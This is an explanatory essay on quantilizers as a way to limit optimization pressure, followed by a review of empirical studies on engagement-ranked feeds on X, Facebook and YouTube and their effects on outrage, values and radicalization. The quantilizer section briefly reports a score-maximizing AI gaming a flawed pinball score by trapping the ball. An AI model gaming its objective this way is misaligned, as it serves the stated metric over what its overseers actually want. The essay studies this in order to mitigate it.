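### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, with its random pick from the top fraction q of options, is a more general way to limit pressure. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It comes with a guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes:

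expected cost of the quantilizer's choice ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a choice from the base distribution

The base distribution is whatever the options come from, such as the plans people would ordinarily propose. Cost here means any harm the target leaves out, and it can't be negative.

Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, and one of them would cause a billion dollars of damage that nobody has noticed. Choosing at random causes an expected million dollars of damage. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring proposals, so each of those has a 1% chance of being chosen instead of 0.1%. If the dangerous proposal is among them, the expected damage rises tenfold, to ten million dollars. If the dangerous proposal has the highest score, an AI that always picks the top scorer will cause the full billion dollars of damage.

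The randomness is essential. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked why the system shouldn't always take the option at the 95th percentile. It would then choose the same option every time, even if that option was the one with the hidden harm. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee scores higher on the target.

A similar bound applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. An item can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, so it is at most n times as likely to be selected as it would be in a single random draw. Choosing the best of ten randomly drawn posts therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of choosing one post at random. The bound is reassuring when n is small, but for the best of ten million posts it allows so much harm that it is nearly useless.

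*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In the pinball game, an AI trained to maximize its score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers that learned from the better-scoring human games did better than the maximizing AI on the true objective in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping-robot game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

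### When a human-made pool is a safe base

The quantilizer's guarantee caps expected harm at 1/q times the pool's average harm. Before relying on a human-made pool, people would therefore have to establish that a random choice from it is already very safe. The 32 flood plans may be safe enough, since competent engineers wrote them for the purpose. A random post from a social network is usually harmless too, but the pool's average harm includes the rare posts that ruin someone's life.

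*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee can hold even if people forget to mention a danger when they set the target, as long as their own behaviour mostly avoids it. A pool of plans by careful engineers reflects their unstated knowledge of such dangers. The guarantee also assumes that an option's hidden effects are mostly bad. If a few options have enormous hidden benefits, a quantilizer may pick them less often than people would, and plain imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

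A quantilizer also requires that no one can flood the pool it draws from. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives their children points for trying new foods, and the family argues about which trivial changes make an old food new. A content farm could exploit the same ambiguity about what counts as new. If it uploads 10,000 versions of one misleading video to a pool of 100,000, and all of them score well, they can fill the entire top tenth, leaving the quantilizer to choose at random among versions of the same video.

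The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If a separate quantilizer with q = 0.1 fills each of 35 places in a feed, a particular sequence can become up to 10³⁵ times as likely as it would be by chance. This doesn't matter much if the harms of the posts add up, but it does if they reinforce one another. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

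### Clickbait from an archive

LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, provides a small example in which nobody could have written the posts for the ranker. The site holds years of posts, and its team used an outside company's recommendation engine to suggest some of them on the front page. One of the developers described the results in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*.

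In an early test of a recommendation engine, randomly chosen users clicked on 20–30% more of the recommendations than a control group did. The engine had achieved this by showing the most clickbait-like posts in the archive, such as one whose title begins "If you weren't such an idiot". The developer called the algorithm "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective." The increase in clicks comes from a randomized comparison, but the assessment of the posts is one developer's judgment, without any measurement of what readers got out of them.

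The engine also received data on whether people finished a post and whether they voted on it, but this didn't solve the problem. Votes were rare, and clickbait got at least as many as newer posts did. The team instead changed how often recommendations rotated, because the engine had kept repeating the same few from the top of its list. They also required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, 30% to be between a month and a year old, and only 20% to be newer. The team kept these changes even though they lowered the click-through rate. The developer then rated the quality of the recommended posts at about seven out of ten.

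## What engagement ranking promotes

On LessWrong, one developer judged the recommended posts by eye. Researchers who study large social networks are more systematic. They collect two feeds for the same person at the same time, one ranked by predicted engagement and one in chronological order, and compare the posts.

### Angry posts that readers didn't ask for

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each person's ranked home feed and covered the page so participants couldn't read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, mixed together in random order.

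For each post, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated the leaning from far left to far right, judged whether the author was hostile to an opposing side, and said how the post changed their opinion of each side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

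| Rating | Difference in the ranked feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
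| Reader wants such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 SD would mean a random post from the ranked feed is angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Among political posts alone, the gap was 0.75 SD, which corresponds to 70%. So the ranker clearly promoted angry posts, but the ranked feed still contained plenty of calm ones.

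Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test rankings and keep the ones that bring people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. They also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the posts, in case the readers' own politics had distorted their ratings of authors, and found the same pattern.

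The last two rows of the table test whether people want the angry posts that the ranker promotes. Readers liked the ranked feed's posts very slightly better overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts they follow. Even so, Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

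The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated posts in a survey, which is different from scrolling through a feed.

### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the survey to build a third feed for each person, based on what they said they wanted to see (their stated preferences). A post scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts out of the roughly twenty available, with ties broken at random.

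This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and contained fewer hostile posts, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

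A small change to the rule removed much of this drawback. When two posts had the same score, the researchers chose the less hostile one instead of picking at random. This made the feed far less hostile without showing readers more posts from their own side. The results might also differ with a larger pool of posts. Engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the twenty posts, and a platform with thousands to choose from could find more civil posts from the other side.

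### Posts that clash with the viewer's values

Some of the difference that Milli and colleagues found may come from strangers' posts in the ranked feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* by examining only which posts from followed accounts reached the For You feed.

Researchers surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments identified the values each post expressed. X's ranker promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

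The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these patterns with what users said they valued. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when they are in opposite orders, and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Compared with users' own values | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
| Values the ranker amplified, all users | −0.15 |
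| Values the ranker amplified, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values the ranker amplified, Republicans | −0.04 |

When a user ranks one value above another, the accounts they follow express the preferred value more often in roughly 60% of pairs, but X's ranker favours it in only about 45%. So people mostly follow accounts that share their values, but X's selection from those accounts leans slightly against their values. A replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence that ranking conflicts with users' values is fairly strong for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans.

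The correlation doesn't show that X learns each person's values and selects the opposite. Epstein and colleagues describe one amplification coefficient for each value, so a ranker that promoted tradition and demoted caring in everyone's feed would produce a negative correlation for anyone who puts caring first. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports a related pattern from an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in which X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

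### How a few replies can steer a feed

Epstein and colleagues think the clash comes from how people reply. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, their browser extension recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to. The posts participants liked and reposted tended to match their values, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats.

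Replies made up 6.8% of these actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user likes 93 posts and replies to 7. If the ranker predicts these actions accurately, the likes contribute 93 points and the replies 189, so the replies supply two thirds of the total. They would still supply over 40% under the August 2026 weights, which count a reply ten times as much as a like.

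This could create a loop. A user replies to argue with a post that offends them. The ranker then predicts more replies to similar posts and places those posts higher, so the user finds more to argue with. Someone who likes twenty gardening posts and argues under two immigration posts could end up with a feed full of immigration posts.

The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence for the clash. The researchers had value labels for only 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The correlation of −0.07 is also close to zero. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, the researchers call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun", but in the paper they say that future work must test the mechanism causally. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), people are more likely to engage with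 content they disagree with. That claim goes beyond the paper's figures, because likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values.

The difference between the parties may have another cause. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X expressed values closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. A ranker that promoted popular posts would therefore suit Republicans better even if Democrats never replied in anger.

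In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to align feeds with values. The Stanford team has produced a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values its user states. A feed reordered this way could have the same drawback as Milli's third feed. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds containing only agreeable values would be "a very scary and dark reality" (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

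### X's boost for friends

In response to the study, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranker had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. In a post that 404 Media quoted in August 2026, Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, posts that provoke anger to get a response. X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

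The change seems to be real. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes Bier's 13 July announcement of a boost for posts between mutuals, people who follow each other. As Mick reads X's public code, a predicted reply between mutuals is worth 20 points. The ordinary weight in August was 5, so the boost adds 15 points and makes the reply worth four times as much. A reply to anyone else counted ten times as much as a like in August, so the formula still favoured replies. Bier gave no data for the fall in ragebait.

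The boost helps friends' posts compete with strangers' posts, but it also increases the advantage of provocative friends. With the August weights, the holiday photograph scored 0.057 and the provocative remark about tipping scored 0.097 when neither author followed the viewer back. If only the photograph comes from a mutual, its score rises to 0.207, well above the remark's. But if both posts come from mutuals, the remark scores 0.847, about four times as much as the photograph.

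X has also built a more direct remedy but has not turned it on. According to Mick, the December code includes a 70% penalty for a stranger's post if its reposts exceed 7% of its likes or its link gets unusually many clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity", although a public safety warning could easily show it too.

### Whether toxic posts cause engagement

Toxic posts benefit a platform that wants engagement only if they make people engage more than they otherwise would. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding such posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The 742 participants installed a browser extension on their computers. For the first two weeks, it only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them.

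The extension hid anything that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies, and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People then used the platforms less. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. People saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. In the abstract of a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also report that people consumed less content. The overall effect was small, at 0.054 SD on an index that combines several kinds of engagement. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. So a platform that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't may lose some of its audience to them.

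Hiding posts might reduce engagement regardless of their content, because a ranker has already picked them for being engaging. The researchers therefore ran a survey experiment without a ranker, in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%, although they knew they wouldn't be paid for doing so.

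The survey also measured how much payment people would require to read similar posts later. There was some evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. They did not ask for more to read a profane post than a milder version, and they found the profane one more entertaining. Hateful posts, unlike profane ones, therefore resemble the outrage in the earlier example, which raised engagement but lowered the value to the user.

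The experiment shows why a ranker might promote toxic posts, but not that any particular ranker does. A formula like X's also subtracts points for predicted mutes, blocks and reports, and large enough penalties could cancel the points gained from curiosity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite some evidence of promotion on other platforms. In an experiment by Guess and colleagues during the 2020 US election, Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms increased both engagement and exposure to uncivil content.

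Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension never hid anything from its own author, so participants weren't reacting to having their posts hidden. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious.

Much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, found no such change. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) covers two randomized trials with 200,000 users. One trial filtered content based on users' reports, and the other used software to score posts and comments as people created them. Filtering changed what people saw, but it did not make them take part more, write less offensive content or visit more often. The browser extension covered three platforms at once and removed most of the toxicity people saw there, which may explain the difference.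 Neighbours may also behave differently from strangers on Twitter. Given the Nextdoor result, it is risky to assume that seeing fewer toxic posts leads people on every platform to write less toxic ones.

### Exposure and effect

Exposure is what a feed shows people, and an effect is a resulting change in what they think, feel or do. Milli's figures for authors' anger measure exposure. Readers' reactions to each post are effects, but immediate ones, and someone who thinks worse of Republicans just after reading a post may have forgotten it a few hours later.

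*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) reports an experiment that measured both in the same people on the social network Bluesky, using rankers the researchers built. The experiment covered eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users.

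Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. If a chronological feed had 20 such posts in every 100, the engagement feed would have had about 27 before the election and 36 after it.

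The effects on people were more mixed. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, a mistake the researchers hadn't predicted. But their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly from the other groups'. Brady concludes that engagement ranking changes what people see "more reliably than it shapes individual actions". The experiment lasted only two months, though, and because Bluesky's users lean left, the results may not hold for a more politically mixed network.

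After the election, people whose feed limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This is further evidence that a feed can show people more outrage without pleasing them more.

A change in behaviour can also come from exposure alone. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) examines what happened when an Indian platform similar to TikTok switched off personalized ranking for some users. The number of toxic posts that a person shares can be broken down as follows:

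toxic shares = posts viewed × share of viewed posts passed on × toxic fraction of those

On the Indian platform, toxic sharing fell more because people viewed fewer posts than because they became less likely to share toxic ones. Suppose someone views 100 posts a day and shares 10% of them, and a fifth of the posts they share are toxic. They share two toxic posts a day. If they find the new feed dull and view only 50 posts, they share one, although their taste for toxic material hasn't changed. Fewer views wouldn't explain the result of the browser experiment, where the average toxicity of people's own posts fell, not just the number of toxic posts.

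Audits that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one may also underestimate the effect of ranking, because people who have learned to write for the ranked feed post the same material to both. Milli avoids part of this problem by asking readers which posts they want, instead of comparing one feed with another.

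## The case that users, not rankers, drive extreme content

The people who consume the most extreme material may have wanted it before any ranker offered it, even when a ranker promotes hateful posts. Sceptics of algorithmic harm think this existing demand explains most extreme viewing. Much of their evidence comes from YouTube, which critics once accused of radicalizing people on a huge scale.

The best-known accusation comes from a 2018 New York Times article, in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos, leading viewers from jogging to ultramarathons and from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "rabbit hole", where recommendations become more extreme, from a "filter bubble",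 where they stay close to what the viewer already watches. A filter bubble might show a gun owner twenty similar videos against gun control, while a rabbit hole would go on to videos claiming that a school shooting was staged.

### Commenters who moved to the far right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large-scale attempt to check the claim. The study covered 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments, and it sorted the political channels into three communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters such as Joe Rogan. Alt-lite channels entertain white supremacist ideas but deny holding them, while Alt-right channels promote them.

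The researchers looked for people who at first commented only on the milder channels and later on Alt-right ones. Among people with light exposure to Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had come from the Alt-lite and 7.6% from the Intellectual Dark Web. The share from mainstream and other media channels never exceeded 6%. In a manual check of 900 comments, only five were critical of the videos.

These percentages describe where Alt-right commenters came from, not how many Alt-lite viewers became more extreme. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 Alt-lite commenters start commenting on Alt-right videos, joining 3,300 others. Those 1,000 would make up 23% of Alt-right commenters but only 1% of Alt-lite commenters.

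Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who clicked on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following YouTube's recommended channels, about one simulated viewer in 25 found an Alt-right channel within five steps. Among those following recommended videos instead, about one in 2,000 did. That second figure is probably too high for someone clicking at random, because more than three quarters of the recommendations were for videos outside the collected channels, and the simulation ignored them. But the recommendations weren't personalized, so the figure could be much too low for someone who already watched such videos.

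The audit is good evidence that people moved towards the far right while using YouTube, but only weak evidence that the recommender caused the shift. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer little insight into why it happened.

### Where the viewers came from

If recommendations lead people toward extreme content, long viewing sessions should end with more radical videos than short ones. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this with the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. On average, radical viewing didn't increase during a session or over the months. The far-right audience was small and stable, and its members tended to visit similar material on other websites, where YouTube's ranker has no influence.

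Most of these records predate the changes YouTube made to its recommender in 2019, so they are the sceptics' best evidence about the algorithm that Tufekci criticized. However, they contain only what people watched, so they wouldn't show any conspiracy videos that YouTube recommended but people ignored.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined browsing data with a survey of the same 1,181 Americans in 2020. The people who watched extremist channels were mostly a small group who had already expressed high resentment about gender and race. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels, and rarely followed the ones they saw.

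The same data can support a more critical reading. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven studies of extremist material and counts six as implicating the recommender in "facilitating pathways" to it. One of the six is an earlier report from Chen's project, in which 9.2% of participants had watched at least one video from an extremist channel. A pathway exists whenever recommendations can lead to such a video, even if hardly anyone follows it. Chen and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether recommendations were sending people down rabbit holes, and concluded that in 2020 they were not.

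### Bots that follow every recommendation

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues removed human choice from the test by using 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that pose as viewers. Each one watched 100 videos with a particular political leaning and then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, appeared in March 2022, so the audit tested the algorithm as it was then or earlier.

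The researchers measured a video's slant by looking at which politicians and commentators its sharers followed on Twitter, using a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Over the 20 recommendations, the average slant of congenial videos became only slightly more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing sock puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones. The right-wing group did, however, receive 37% more very right-wing recommendations at the end than at the start.

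The researchers also checked the recommendations against lists of conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the sock puppets were shown at least one. A low rate can affect many viewers because it applies at every step. If each of 20 recommendations independently has a 2% chance of being problematic, about a third of viewers will see at least one.

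How worrying this is depends on which channels are listed as problematic. The lists include QAnon and white identity channels, but also socialist channels and the Intellectual Dark Web. A sock puppet could count as having encountered problematic content if YouTube recommended it a Joe Rogan interview.

A sock puppet that accepts every recommendation also can't show what a real person would have watched instead. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to supply that comparison. It used 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, chosen to include many with far-right videos. In early 2023, four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one took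 the top "up next" video each time, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations generally watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap between the person and the "up next" bot by 0.003, on a scale where partisanship has a standard deviation of 0.08. Thirty more such videos would widen the gap by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation.

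Even after someone watched three or four far-right videos in a row, the recommendations were more moderate than what that person watched next. In another test, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit, also worked on this experiment. He summed up the result by saying people who followed the algorithm at random would probably consume less radical content than they typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

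The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 led passive viewers to extreme videos. It doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender, though, because their real histories include videos that YouTube had recommended. Suppose the sidebar offers nine cookery videos and one white nationalist video. A bot that clicks at random will usually watch cookery. A person who always picks the white nationalist video will look much more extreme than the recommender, even though the recommender supplied that video.

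Some newer evidence also suggests that recommenders can steer users towards milder content. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports an audit in which the feed's recommendations moved from political videos towards ordinary entertainment.

### Slanting the recommendations on purpose

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of recommendations that were more one-sided than YouTube's own. They built a copy of the site and ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each following video from four recommendations. For one group, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other group got an even split. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube, without personalization,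 and adjusted the balance.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their political attitudes. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. On an attitude scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the largest shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates, both in just one of the three experiments.

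This is less surprising given that the difference in viewing was too small to change many people's minds about the minimum wage. Each person chose at most four videos, so 6 percentage points is about a quarter of a video and 12 points is about half a video.

The fourth experiment is a stronger test of the rabbit hole. In 2024, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Moderates' opinions depended on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade, but the increase in extremity made no detectable difference. However, the sessions in these experiments were short, averaging 23 minutes in the first three, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months or years of exposure.

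### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues ran much longer experiments on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, in a collaboration between outside academics and Meta. They moved a random subset of each group to chronological feeds for three months. These people saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Issue opinions and political knowledge didn't change significantly either.

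In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 Facebook users in their experiment. Those users saw more content from the other side and less incivility. The researchers had chosen eight attitudes to measure in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and none changed measurably.

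In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook's ranked feed was not in its normal state during the chronological-feed experiment. After the election, the company made temporary emergency changes to reduce false claims about voter fraud. They argued that these changes reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues defended the experiment as a valid comparison with the algorithm people had at the time.

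Random assignment makes the comparison fair for late 2020, but it doesn't show how the ordinary algorithm would have performed. The objection most weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because Nyhan's experiment changed a different aspect of the feed and also found no effect on them, though it ran during the same unusual election.

A more serious limit of the Meta experiments is that three months without a ranked feed may not undo the effects of years with one. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the ranked feed on shifted political opinions, but turning it off didn't shift them back. The Meta experiments also couldn't detect the effect of people learning to write angrier posts, since users with and without the ranked feed would both see those posts.

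### Similar problems without engagement ranking

If users are the main cause, a network should develop some of the same problems without a ranker. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network of 500 users. A language model generated each user's posts, reposts and follows from a persona drawn from a US election survey. The network soon divided by party. About 92% of links between party supporters joined people from the same party, based on the network's score on a standard index. Ten percent of posts received 90% of the reposts, and users who were more partisan tended to have slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

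Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. Their basic model doesn't quite support this, because half of each ten-post timeline consisted of strangers' posts chosen for high engagement. A better test is the version that showed strangers' posts newest first. The most popular user's follower count fell from about 203 to 56, so engagement ranking had helped to concentrate attention. But the parties remained just as separate, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

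So in the simulation, users' choices about whom to follow and what to repost were enough to divide the network. But with a correlation of 0.11, partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. The language model may also exaggerate how partisan people are, especially when its instructions include a user's politics. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users more cautiously, to compare possible changes before testing them on people. Larooij and Törnberg likewise present their findings as a starting point for further research.

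### Whether demand clears the ranker

The sceptics have shown that most extreme viewing on YouTube follows existing tastes. That doesn't rule out a role for the ranker, because an engagement ranker uses those tastes to decide what to show. A formula like X's does this by using the predicted probability that a person will click or reply. If a conspiracy video attracts 1% of ordinary viewers but 40% of one particular group, the ranker will show it repeatedly to that group and to almost no one else, so a study of average viewers would find nothing wrong.

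A ranker adds to the harm only to the extent that the same people would consume less of the material with a different one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite YouTube's claim that its 2019 changes cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. If that is roughly right, the ranker can make a large difference, and many viewers did not find the same videos on YouTube by other means, though some may have gone to other sites. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users largely replaced its conspiracy content with similar material from other sites, so total consumption hardly changed.

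Recommendations can also increase viewing among people who have already chosen a channel. Someone who subscribes to an extremist channel might watch two of its videos a week through links on a forum, but ten if YouTube keeps placing them on the homepage. Chen and colleagues note that subscriptions prompt recommendations, but their results don't measure how much subscribers would have watched without them. In Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), Brendan Nyhan, who worked on both Chen's study and the Facebook experiments, said YouTube was still hosting the material for free and "funneling it to subscribers".

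The experiments by Liu's team and those on Facebook and Instagram mainly measure effects on average users, and for them the sceptics' case is strong. But the experiments could miss a quite different effect on the small minority who watch a lot of extreme material. If 1% of the participants in one of Liu's experiments moved from the middle of the attitude scale to one end, the average would change by only 0.005. The smallest change the first three experiments could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04.

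Only Chen's study and the counterfactual bot experiment examine that minority closely. Far-right histories made up about 1% of those Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled for the bots, so they deliberately added more to have enough to study. One percent of YouTube's 250 million American users would be 2.5 million people. The experiment showed that in 2023 the recommender usually offered these viewers milder videos than they chose. But bots have no opinions to change, so it couldn't measure how years of recommendations had affected the people whose histories the bots copied.

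## Whether ranking changes the people it serves

Only studies of real users can show whether ranking changes people's opinions or tastes. This question is separate from whether a ranker has an incentive to change them, meaning that the change would raise its score on its target. A feed can change people without that incentive, just as a bus company that drops a stop to save fuel can change where people shop.

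### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76%) had been using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 (24%) the chronological feed. The experiment could therefore test the effect of switching ranking off in the first group and on in the second.

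The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their usual feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
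| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last row, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, which is small for one person but could matter across an electorate. On individual questions, people who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

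The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The ranked feed was about 20% more likely than the chronological one to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal posts. It showed posts by news organizations 58% less often.

These results are specific to X in 2023, and another platform's ranker might favour the other side or neither. As in other comparisons of the two feeds, some of the effect may come from strangers' posts.

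### What people kept following

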